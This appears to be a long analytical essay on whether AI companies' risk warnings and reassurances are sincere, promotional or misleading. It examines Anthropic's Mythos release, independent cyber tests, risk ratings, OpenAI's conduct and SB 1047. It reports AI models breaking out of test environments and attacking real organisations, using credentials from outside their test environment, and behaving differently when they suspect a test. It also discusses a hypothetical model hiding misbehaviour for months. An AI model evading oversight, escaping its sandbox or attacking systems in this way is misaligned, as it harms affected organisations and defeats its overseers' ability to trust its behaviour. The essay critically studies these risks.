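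The remaining premise, that the evidence is too thin, is partly true. No AI has come close to killing everybody, so warnings of extinction rest on argument and expert judgement. Kayser-Bril wrote in April that executives rely more on the images of *Terminator* and *The Matrix* than on facts. An OpenAI model later broke out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which is evidence that developers can lose control of a model, though it is a long way from extinction. Thin evidence can still persuade honest people, so the premise fails if plenty of experts with nothing to sell are also worried.

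### Insincere, profitable, or worded for effect

Alexander, a blogger with a long-standing interest in AI risk, makes that reply. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. He also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both began campaigning about the danger in 2023. They shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning with Yann LeCun, who runs an AI company and says he isn't worried.

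Alexander also argues that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had those companies. Amodei took part in a long debate about the risks of superintelligence in October 2013, when he did not work in technology. According to Platformer, Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Elon Musk spoke of "summoning the demon" in 2014.

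How much this settles depends on whether the sceptic means that the companies do not believe their own warnings, that they believe them and happen to profit, or that they believe them but choose the wording for its effect on an audience.

Alexander's evidence is very strong against the claim that the warnings are insincere, at least for Amodei. His concern was expressed in private eight years before he founded his company, so it is unlikely to have been marketing. Former employees have also risked money to give warnings. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. The evidence of sincerity is weaker for Musk. He signed an open letter in March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and announced his own AI company that July. Kayser-Bril complains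 that none of the executives who signed the letter kept to it. A company may sincerely want everyone to stop and still refuse to stop alone, but this excuse is less convincing for a company that entered the field after the letter than for one already in it.

The argument from experts has gaps. The survey question combined extinction with a permanent loss of power, so someone who answered 10% may think extinction alone is much less likely. Alexander says that people at AI companies are no more likely to raise the alarm than outsiders, but his figures do not compare the two groups. Hinton worked at Google until he resigned in 2023, so he became an outsider only when he began to campaign.

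Early belief in the danger can also be explained by who became the head of an AI company. In 2015, people who expected AI to become the most powerful technology in history were more likely than most to start an AI company and to persuade investors that it was worth billions. Altman co-founded OpenAI in the same year as his warning, and he and his colleagues gave the danger as part of their reason for founding it. Sincere alarm would then be common among heads of AI companies because it helps people get there, and the sceptics would be partly right to connect the warnings with commercial success.

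None of Alexander's evidence refutes Serazio's version, because Serazio says the warnings sell AI whether that is "intentional or not". But he claims very little. Hinton's warnings also make AI sound powerful, so on this view they are advertising too, and calling a warning advertising no longer helps a reader decide whether to believe it. Most people who warn of a danger benefit somehow when others listen. Serazio accepts that the risks may be real, and a reader still has to look at the evidence for each warning.

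The claim that companies choose their words for effect is the most useful of the three, because outsiders can check it. They can compare what a company tells specialists with what it tells everyone else, and compare both with the results of independent tests. They can make all of these comparisons for Anthropic's 2026 release of Mythos.

### "Too dangerous to release"

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the general public. According to its *Project Glasswing* page, access went to launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to over 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They were to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems before criminals had anything similar. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to the effort.

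News coverage soon settled on the phrase "too dangerous to release", which Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, still used in a photo caption in June. The phrase can be read in three ways. On the catastrophic reading, the model is dangerous in anyone's hands and its escape would be a disaster. Newport's *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?* quotes the *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman, who feared that every criminal and terrorist would be able to hack major infrastructure if the model became widely available. On the temporary reading, the public should wait until defenders have repaired the worst flaws and the company has built safeguards. On the promotional reading, the model is not very dangerous and the restriction was a publicity stunt.

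Anthropic's documents fit the temporary reading. The system card attributes the decision largely to the model's cybersecurity skills, and a footnote adds that the company's safety policy did not require it. The card also concludes that "catastrophic risks remain low". Carlini and colleagues wrote on the day of the announcement that Anthropic's eventual goal was to let its users deploy models of this class safely and at scale, once it could block their most dangerous outputs. So the company had put the narrower meaning in writing before most of the headlines appeared, but readers had to open a document of more than 200 pages or a very technical blog post to find it.

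The public wording was looser on another point. The Project Glasswing page states that Mythos had "already identified thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities", which are flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about. In their technical post, Carlini and colleagues call most of these "potential vulnerabilities" and add that they cannot be certain how severe they are. Professional reviewers had checked 198 reports by hand, and their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and came within one level in 98%. That is good evidence that most of the others were real, but Anthropic was extrapolating from 198 reports to thousands, and the reviewers were looking at the bugs that the model rated most severe. Anthropic could easily have added "potential" to the public page. It is fair to say that it worded this claim for effect, although the effect was probably small.

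### What the demonstrations proved

Critics raised technical objections within days. In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, Marcus first objected that Anthropic had made its browser test much easier than real life. In that test, Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, called exploits. It succeeded 181 times, while Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts.

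The test target imitated Firefox but lacked its sandbox, the barrier that keeps a malicious web page away from the rest of the computer. Marcus was therefore right that a criminal could not have taken over an ordinary user's machine with these exploits alone. Carlini and colleagues disclosed the missing sandbox in a footnote, but few of Friedman's readers will have seen it. Opus 4.6 faced the same simplified target, so the comparison between the models is fair, unlike OpenAI's comparison of Astra with Sol. The test supports the temporary reading because it shows a huge jump in a dangerous skill, but it gives little support to the catastrophic one.

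Carlini and colleagues also reported that Mythos had chained four flaws in an attack that did escape a browser's sandbox. Nobody outside Anthropic could check this in April, because the software's makers had repaired fewer than 1% of the flaws Anthropic had found, and publishing the rest would have helped criminals. Newport complained that the model was hard to judge because Anthropic had kept it private.

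When a company withholds details, honest discretion and convenient vagueness look the same from outside. To help distinguish them, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file, for several of its unpublished attacks and reports. Nobody can work out the file from its hash or later substitute a different file with the same hash. Anthropic promised to publish the files within a set time after reporting each flaw, and anyone will then be able to confirm that it had them in April. Carlini and colleagues admit that until then a hash proves nothing about what is in a file, which could be empty. But a company that had invented its findings would be exposed when the deadline for publishing them arrived.

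Some other flaws described in the post were less alarming than the headlines. A 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Anthropic itself said a 16-year-old bug in the video software FFmpeg was "not a critical severity vulnerability". The most serious example was in FreeBSD, another operating system, where Mythos wrote an attack that gave a stranger on the network full control of the machine.

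Marcus next objected, drawing on Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, that cheaper models could do much of the same work. Fort's company, AISLE, sells a competing system for finding flaws. Fort gave eight small, inexpensive models the faulty FreeBSD function with a description of its surroundings, and all eight found the flaw. The OpenBSD bug was harder. Only one of the eight worked out the full sequence of steps, and another classified the code as safe.

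In Anthropic's test, Mythos first had to find the function among a great many others. Fort acknowledged this. After a reader's challenge, he also tested whether the small models could tell faulty code from repaired code, running six models three times on each version of the FreeBSD function.

| Model | Flaw reported in the faulty code | Flaw reported in the repaired code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 runs | 0 of 3 runs |
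| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Half of the models gave the same answer whether or not the flaw was there, so their success on the faulty code is not evidence that they can find it. Overall, the models raised a false alarm in 12 of 18 runs on repaired code. At that rate, a search through 1,000 sound functions would produce about 670 false alarms. The real number would be lower, because repaired code resembles faulty code more than most code does, but checking the alarms would still be a lot of work. Fort responds that a well-designed system around the model can filter out the errors, and his company has found real flaws in heavily tested software this way.

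Newport used Fort's result to argue that Mythos had changed little, but he counted it twice. He listed a finding by the head of Hugging Face and "an experiment" by Fort as separate evidence until a reader pointed out that the Hugging Face executive was quoting Fort. The error need not have been deliberate, but it is the same kind a company makes when it treats one success as typical.

Fort also conceded that Mythos stood apart in building complex attacks. That concession matters because *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) later listed this skill as one of Anthropic's primary reasons for the limited release. In April the company had mostly spoken of finding and exploiting flaws together. Both sides could be right, since the critics showed that finding flaws was nothing new and Anthropic was more worried about exploiting them. Anthropic could have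 prevented much of the dispute by stressing the difference from the start.

### Independent tests

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, ran its own tests of Mythos. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system. This again supports the temporary reading, since poorly defended organisations had good reason to want some time.

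Marcus's last objection was that Mythos was only slightly better than other recent models. Newport made a similar point with a benchmark on which Mythos scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains why such comparisons mislead. On several of the older benchmarks, the best models were already close to the highest possible score. Some testers had also used an early version of Mythos, which was about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, rather than the stronger version that Anthropic gave its partners.

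Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about 15 benchmarks, most of them measuring the ability to build exploits. Mythos scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, while GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. A lead that large helps explain a decision to give defenders a head start, but keeping the model private permanently would have achieved much less, since other developers were likely to catch up within months.

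Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos was much better at finding flaws. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools, several of which had already been used to check the code.

### The June release and the vulnerability records

Two months after the announcement, on 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone. Marcus called this "Scare, hype, release" and wrote that Mythos was suddenly no longer too dangerous. The release looks like a retreat only if the original warning is read as a warning of catastrophe. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the public version, Fable 5, passes risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to the weaker Opus 4.8. The version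 with some of those safeguards lifted, Mythos 5, went only to a small group of approved users. Bloomberg Law reported the release under the headline *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Anthropic had said in April that wider access would depend on safeguards, and it followed that plan, faster than the more frightened coverage had led readers to expect.

The sceptics have a point about the price, though. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models and launched after two months of free publicity. A warning can be accurate and also be very effective at promoting a product.

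The danger also worried officials. DW reported that on 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for foreign nationals, including the company's own employees. Anthropic returned its models to the market at the start of July, after what Fortune (2026) described as two weeks of work with the government. Officials may have been reacting partly to Anthropic's own warnings, so the order is not independent evidence of danger, but it is evidence that a warning can lead to a company temporarily losing its customers.

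Epoch AI found that 21 large organisations reported 142% more serious software vulnerabilities in April than the 2025 average, and 262% more in May. Part of the rise must come from the amount of searching Anthropic was paying for, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent $100 million on them. Epoch AI expected the counts to grow further, because flaws often enter the public record some time after they are discovered.

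If attackers exploit a fixed share of the recorded flaws, the number they exploit more than doubles when the total does. That would be a real increase in danger, but not a catastrophe. The records are hard to explain as promotion, because publicity does not create flaws in software. But they do not show how bad things would have been if Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone in April, because the restriction was meant to let people repair flaws before anyone could use them.

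### GPT-2 and the price of a warning

Marcus thinks the same people have been repeating this routine since 2019. In February of that year OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly fluent paragraphs, and withheld the full version. Kherroubi Garcia quotes the reason it gave, "our concerns about malicious applications of the technology". Amodei and two other future founders of Anthropic were among those responsible. OpenAI released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

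The two cases are similar, but the evidence in 2019 was much weaker. OpenAI could show that GPT-2 wrote plausible fake news, but had to guess what people would do with it. In 2026 Anthropic could count working exploits, and a government laboratory repeated part of the work. The staged release of GPT-2 was a reasonable precaution against a misuse that did become common with later models. OpenAI had no product to sell in 2019, so it gave up no income by waiting, and it got a lot of attention.

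That makes cost useful for judging a warning. A company that wants only publicity can issue a warning and sell the product the same day. Anthropic gave up two months of general sales of its best model while its rivals were selling theirs. It may have given up less than it seems, because it might not have had enough computing power to serve everyone anyway. Dresser told OpenAI's staff that Anthropic had failed to buy enough, though she was writing to encourage their sales team and had a reason to stress a rival's problems.

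OpenAI's decision in autumn 2026 to abandon the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns is harder to explain as publicity. The company had strong commercial reasons to release the model, and could have published an alarming system card with it if it wanted to cause alarm. It may have been protecting itself, since a model that misbehaves drives away customers and attracts regulators, especially after the attack on Hugging Face. But that motive makes sense only if OpenAI believed that the model might misbehave. The decision is not evidence either way about warnings of extinction, which sceptics find hardest to take seriously and over which no company has yet given up a product.

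## Reassurance, doubt and silence from developers and their allies

A warning can help an AI company by making its product look powerful. The company also gains when customers, investors and legislators believe that the danger is small or too uncertain to act on. The tobacco industry paid to spread the same belief about smoking. Developers and their allies can encourage this belief about AI by offering reassurance without stating how large the risk is, demanding proof that nobody can supply yet, or keeping unwelcome results private.

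### One clean test, described in different ways

Suppose a developer runs a model 300 times to see whether it deletes a user's files without permission, and it never does. If the true rate of deletion is p, the chance of seeing no deletions is (1 − p)^300. For a rate of 1% that chance is about 5%, so the test makes rates above 1% unlikely. For a rate of one in 1,000 it is 74%, so the test would usually miss the problem. The developer could truthfully describe the result in any of these ways:

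| Statement | Why it is true | What a listener may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| "We found no evidence that the model deletes files without permission" | It deleted nothing in 300 runs | It never does this |
| "We cannot rule out that the model deletes files without permission" | Rates of up to about 1% fit the result | The testers saw something worrying |
| "The risk is low" | A rate below 1% seems low if users can restore their files | Someone compared the risk with an agreed limit |

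A marketing department would probably pick the first statement, and a company that wanted to justify a restricted release would pick the second. A developer could say just as briefly that the model deleted no files in 300 runs, so the rate is probably below 1%. Readers could then work out what a given rate would mean in use. At one deletion in 1,000 runs, a model that carries out a million tasks a day would delete somebody's files 1,000 times a day.

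A statement that there is "no evidence" of a problem is also only as reliable as the search behind it. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did), Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed some transcripts, and a fourth break-in came to light in August. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious. Anthropic could truthfully have said in July that it had no evidence of a fourth break-in, whereas a statement now that it has no evidence of a fifth would be based on thousands of times as many transcripts.

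A clean result is weaker evidence if the model behaves better because it suspects a test. Anthropic looks for this with tools that read a model's internal states. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that suspicion of a test shaped a substantive choice by Mythos 5.2, its strongest model, in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. If the model in the file test had behaved better for this reason in 43% of the runs, only 171 runs would count, and the limit would rise from 1% to about 1.7%. This small increase assumes that the other 171 runs resemble real use. If the model recognises tests mainly in situations where it would otherwise misbehave, the clean result is much weaker evidence.

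### What "low" commits a company to

Anthropic publishes a rating of the risk that one of its models, acting on its own, makes a later catastrophe much more likely, for example by altering the results of safety research. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) called this risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic used almost the same words for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In April, *Alignment Risk Update* (Anthropic, 2026) rated the risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". The rating rose to "low" in August and was still "low" for Mythos 5.2 in November.

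According to a footnote in the April document, the harm Anthropic has in mind is something like an increase of 50% or more in the likelihood of a global catastrophe. If that likelihood were 2%, a model that raised it to 3% would qualify. But the summary attaches no number to "very low", and what counts as low depends on the harm. One in 1,000 is a low yearly risk of burglary, but if one flight in 1,000 crashed, the world would lose about 100 airliners a day.

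Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) breaks the argument into eight claims, whose headings also express probability in words. Severe misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) that is hidden and pervasive is "very unlikely", and Anthropic is "somewhat likely" to mitigate any catastrophic harm from it. The chance that such misalignment exists and Anthropic fails to mitigate such harm is 0.4% if those phrases mean 1% and 60%, but 2.5%, about six times as high, if they mean 5% and 50%.

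Anthropic can reasonably argue that nobody can measure such probabilities and that a precise figure would suggest knowledge it lacks. It has also changed its rating in response to bad news, while the tobacco companies kept the same public position for decades. Anthropic cited "increased uncertainty" after the break-ins when it moved the rating to "low".

Even so, the choice of word seems to make little difference. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, the system card's summary rated the risk "low" while its body rated it "very low". Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary to "very low" on 25 June, then raised the rating to "low" seven weeks later. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company did not plan to release a stronger internal model, but it was not slowing development broadly.

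*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a complaint by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy drops the company's commitment to slow down or stop, whatever its rivals do, if it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. The April document says that Anthropic must speed up its work on safeguards "to keep risks low", but it gives no scale for "low", so outsiders cannot tell when the company has failed.

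Outside reviewers have mostly accepted Anthropic's conclusions while disputing its reasoning. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that the February report did not adequately support its separate rating of "very low" for the risk from AI that automates research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

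For automated research, Anthropic does use a numerical threshold, which is a sustained doubling in the pace of its development caused by AI. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR estimated a speed-up of about 1.9 times, possibly as much as 3, and he therefore disputes Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. He tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk is "low", but he has much less basis for disputing that rating, because he thinks such ratings ultimately come down to "vibes".

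METR's reviewers have also worked under restrictions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that they saw only Anthropic's internal report and that the company could have vetoed their review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

The test figures for Mythos 5.2 are hard to interpret. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that in a deliberately weakened test environment, the model used credentials or files from outside the environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. That large improvement supports the word "low". But Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and suspicion of being tested affects Mythos 5.2's choices more often than it did those of the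 earlier models. cheema credits Anthropic with a serious effort to measure this awareness, but complains that the company gives little or no estimate of how it affects behaviour. The rise in suspicion, 11 points since Opus 5, is probably too small to explain most of the 36-point fall in misbehaviour, but only Anthropic could easily check.

### "Misaligned goals"

A reassurance can also mislead by answering a narrower question than the one people asked. The Star's *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that 22 members of Congress wrote to Anthropic about the break-ins. In its response to Congress, Anthropic blamed a "misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Its models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, and a mistake had connected them to the real internet. If "misaligned goals" means Claude wanted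 to do harm for its own ends, the statement is defensible, but most readers would take it to mean that the models had behaved properly.

Anthropic was franker in its other accounts. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated 31 August, lists a security failure and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. On 9 September Anthropic wrote that Claude's actions "were misaligned", though "within a narrow scope". It had also edited one transcript to make it clearer to Mythos 5 that it was not in a simulation, and the model still attacked.

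On the historians' checklist, this case has a motive, since Anthropic was facing congressional scrutiny, and a mechanism, since it used "goals" where "actions" would have been more informative. There is also some evidence of knowledge, because Anthropic had described both alignment problems in earlier system cards. The innocent explanation is that the company answered before finishing its analysis. It later walked the statement back, and Amodei accepted that it could have handled the matter better.

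Anthropic had also assured Congress that the safeguards on its commercial models would have prevented the break-ins. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wrote back to press for fuller answers, saying that nobody outside the company could evaluate this claim while it withheld the logs (Casar, 2026). Anthropic published one transcript in September and planned an independent review by METR. These steps answer part of his objection.

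### Research and staff that companies kept quiet

In 2025 WIRED reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's harm to the economy. The report, excerpted in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, cited four anonymous people who said the change had contributed to at least two departures, including that of the economist Tom Cunningham. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that his farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". He went to work at METR.

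OpenAI replied that it had only widened the team's scope. Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* quotes a statement that the team also studies where "societal impacts" are emerging. It also quotes an internal message arguing that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects, but that as the leading company in the field "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes". The message could mean that OpenAI should publish bad news together with a remedy, or that bad news should wait until there is one.

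The claim that OpenAI withheld research on jobs is plausible but unproven. OpenAI would gain from a more optimistic picture of employment, and reluctance to publish unfavorable findings could help create one. But no withheld study has surfaced, so outsiders cannot judge what any such study found or whether it was sound. The likely harm is also smaller than in the tobacco case because independent economists can study employment without OpenAI's help, although they would find it harder to replace its data on how people use ChatGPT.

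From at least 2019, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company and forbade them to reveal that the promise existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The practice became public in May 2024, after Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and Kelsey Piper described the terms in Vox. Sam Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the threat to employees' shares, and that OpenAI had never taken any back. Piper then reported on company documents, signed by Altman, that gave the company the power to take back shares. OpenAI dropped the terms and released former staff from them.

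The OpenAI documents are real, and the company benefited from a financial threat that could work without being carried out. The effect is harder to establish, because nobody knows which former employees had something to say and kept quiet. Lawyers often put non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements out of habit. That might explain the clause itself, but not why OpenAI tied it to shares that people already owned or why it kept the terms secret.

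Researchers who leave do not always allege suppression. Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in October 2024, listed "more freedom to publish" among his reasons in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, but also called the company an exciting place to work. Departing staff can also now reach a large audience. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reports that a resignation letter by a researcher named Coxon drew more than 100 million views within days in September and led three senators with different views on AI to back the same bill. That is hard to reconcile with a general silence, though one person's letter cannot replace a company's records.

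A company can also disclose a fact where few people will notice it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* points out that most coverage of the August risk report led with the change from "very low" to "low". Further into the report, Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon had not run on conversations with its contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. Journalists chose the headline, and Anthropic did publish the lapse, but anyone who relied on its safeguards during those eleven months had a partly untrue reassurance.

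### Proof that nobody can supply yet

Sceptics often ask for proof that AI can cause a catastrophe before governments regulate it. That proof would come only with the catastrophe itself, so a legislator who insists on it has in effect decided to wait. Tobacco companies kept calling for more research however much was done. A fair way to tell their tactic from an honest demand for evidence is to ask what result would satisfy the person making the demand. Someone who wanted to see a model attack a real organisation without being told to has had several examples since July 2026. If that person now asks for a deliberate attack, and later for a fatal one, the demand has become a way to postpone a decision on regulation.

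Campaigners for a ban can set impossible standards too. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, organised a public statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. Developers can hardly produce that agreement about a system that nobody has built.

### What opponents said about SB 1047

In the 2024 fight over California's SB 1047, boosters raised doubt about a law rather than a risk. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from certain kinds of attack. The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed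 it in September.

The start-up investor Y Combinator and founders it had backed wrote that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse of their software. The version of the bill then before the legislature required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. But perjury means knowingly lying under oath, so an honest developer who failed to foresee a misuse would not have committed perjury. The claim had no basis after legislators removed the perjury provision in August.

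Opponents also objected that the shutdown rule would wreck open-source AI, in which developers publish models for others to adapt. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that people would hesitate to build on a program that somebody might switch off. By then the bill limited the rule to models and copies under the developer's control. OpenAI warned that the bill could drive engineers and companies out of California. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that it applied to any developer doing business in the state, so companies could not avoid it by moving their headquarters.

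The opponents had better arguments than these. Under the bill, a company that published a model would have remained partly responsible for versions modified by other people, unless those people spent heavily on the changes. Nobody knew how to make a published model safe against every later modification, so Meta, for example, might reasonably have stopped publishing its largest models. Newsom, who did not repeat the claim about jail, objected that the bill judged models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them, and could give the public "a false sense of security".

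The historians' definition of manufactured ignorance fits badly here, because the text of SB 1047 was public and nobody kept it from the audience. Selective reading is a better description. Some opponents may have read an old draft, but that does not excuse anyone who repeated a claim after Wiener had corrected it.

Industry money has since moved into elections. Leading the Future, a political fund whose early backers included Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, made Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law, one of its first targets. In early 2026 an affiliated group ran advertisements about his former job at Palantir, a data company, and its work for immigration authorities. Attacking an opponent on whatever worries voters is ordinary campaigning, but voters learned nothing from these advertisements about the AI law that had made him a target.

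### The case that the warnings outrun the evidence

Boosters reply that those who warn about AI are the ones exaggerating. *'Panic-inducing'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing and called his comments "panic-inducing". In July, *Security expert* (Crilly, 2026) reported a specialist's view that Anthropic's dire warnings about its own AI were "pure hype".

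The best evidence for reassurance comes from safety researchers. METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's reports but still agrees that the risk from Anthropic's models in July was low. In the four break-ins that Anthropic assessed, the models never went beyond the exercises they had been given, and the company found no incident of similar severity in 481 million transcripts. No AI system has caused a catastrophe, and a public that expects one may support bad laws or reject useful tools. If companies must give a scale when they say "low risk", people who warn that AI will probably be a disaster should give one too.

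This is a good case against confident predictions of extinction. It is weaker against warnings about nearer-term risks, because models attacked real organisations in 2026 and Anthropic raised its own rating as a result. It is also consistent to call current models safe enough and later ones dangerous. In April Anthropic admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It judged the errors tolerable for Mythos Preview but wrote that the same standard of rigour "would be insufficient for more capable future models". It had more capable models four months later, when it raised the rating.

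### How black is the box?

Alondra Nelson's charge that AI companies pass off knowledge they withhold as mystery fits some of these cases better than others. Anthropic knows what its incident logs contain and what it redacted from the April document, but it did not call either unknowable. It marked the redactions, gave misuse and commercial secrecy as the reasons, and promised to ask internal and external reviewers whether the redactions were appropriate.

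Other gaps in knowledge exist because nobody has done the work. Anthropic screens training tasks for faults that might teach a model to cheat, but says it has "not quantified the effectiveness" of that screening, which caught many faults and missed some. The effect on Mythos 5.2 of suspecting that it is being tested is a similar gap. A company that blamed these gaps on the complexity of neural networks would deserve Nelson's criticism, because it could pay for the missing measurements.

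But developers also have questions that more spending cannot yet answer. Engineers train a model rather than write its behaviour themselves, and nobody can read off every goal the finished model might pursue. In its April document, Anthropic considers a model so worried about being caught that it would do nothing noticeably wrong for many months after release. Anthropic thinks this very unlikely for its earlier models, partly because they seemed incapable of hiding so much, but concedes that in such a case good behaviour would not be sufficient evidence of good intentions. Outsiders with access to all the company's logs would face the same difficulty.

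Developers can observe more of what happens inside their models than they could a few years ago. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that in about 29% of transcripts, Anthropic's tools detected that Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested but did not write this down. Such tools require access to the model's internal workings, which Anthropic does not publish. The claim that "nobody understands these systems" is therefore becoming less true of the companies that build them, though it is still nearly as true of everyone else.

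## Misleading claims by critics

Most critics of AI companies are outsiders. They rarely have unpublished test results to hide, so when they mislead, they usually do it with public evidence. Some argue that AI is weak or that its dangers are invented, and others argue that a catastrophe is near.

### The 95% of pilots that failed

In August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that 95% of companies' pilot projects with generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) were failing. The figure came from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by Challapally, Pease and colleagues from NANDA, an MIT research project. They labelled their findings preliminary and based them on a review of over 300 publicly announced AI projects, interviews with people from 52 organisations and a survey of 153 senior leaders at four conferences. But Fortune described the sample as 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees.

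The 95% figure has at least three meanings. The report's summary gives it as the share of organisations getting "zero return" from generative AI. A later page says that only 5% of custom AI tools for businesses reach production, meaning regular use. Fortune wrote that about 5% of pilots achieve rapid revenue growth. A tool that staff use daily and that saves a little money would count as a success under the second meaning but not the third.

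The podcaster Rob Wiblin points out that 80% of the surveyed companies had never piloted a custom tool. Another 15% tried without success and 5% succeeded, so the failure rate among those that tried was 75%. BigDATAwire notes that the report counted a pilot as a failure if it brought some benefit but no sustained gain in profit. Wiblin concludes that the real finding points in roughly the opposite direction from the headline. His conclusion also goes too far, because three failures in four is still a poor record, even if the strict definition explains part of it.

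The sample is also too small to give a precise estimate. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) objects that the chart behind the number gives no sample sizes. If the chart describes the 52 organisations, 5% is two or three of them, and three successes in 52 would be consistent with a true rate from about 1% to 16%.

Investors took the report as an indictment of AI as a whole, according to a later column in Fortune (2025), but the report's claims were narrower. The commentator Tim Sanders quotes NANDA's mission as building the infrastructure for "an internet of AI agents". The report blamed the failures partly on tools that cannot remember or adapt, a gap that such agents would fill. NANDA's researchers therefore had an interest in finding that existing tools disappoint, and their work gave a memorable number to people who are sceptical of all AI.

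### Apple's puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested "reasoning models", which write out long chains of steps before they answer, on four kinds of puzzle, making each one gradually harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so seven disks need 127 moves, eight need 255 and 15 need 32,767.

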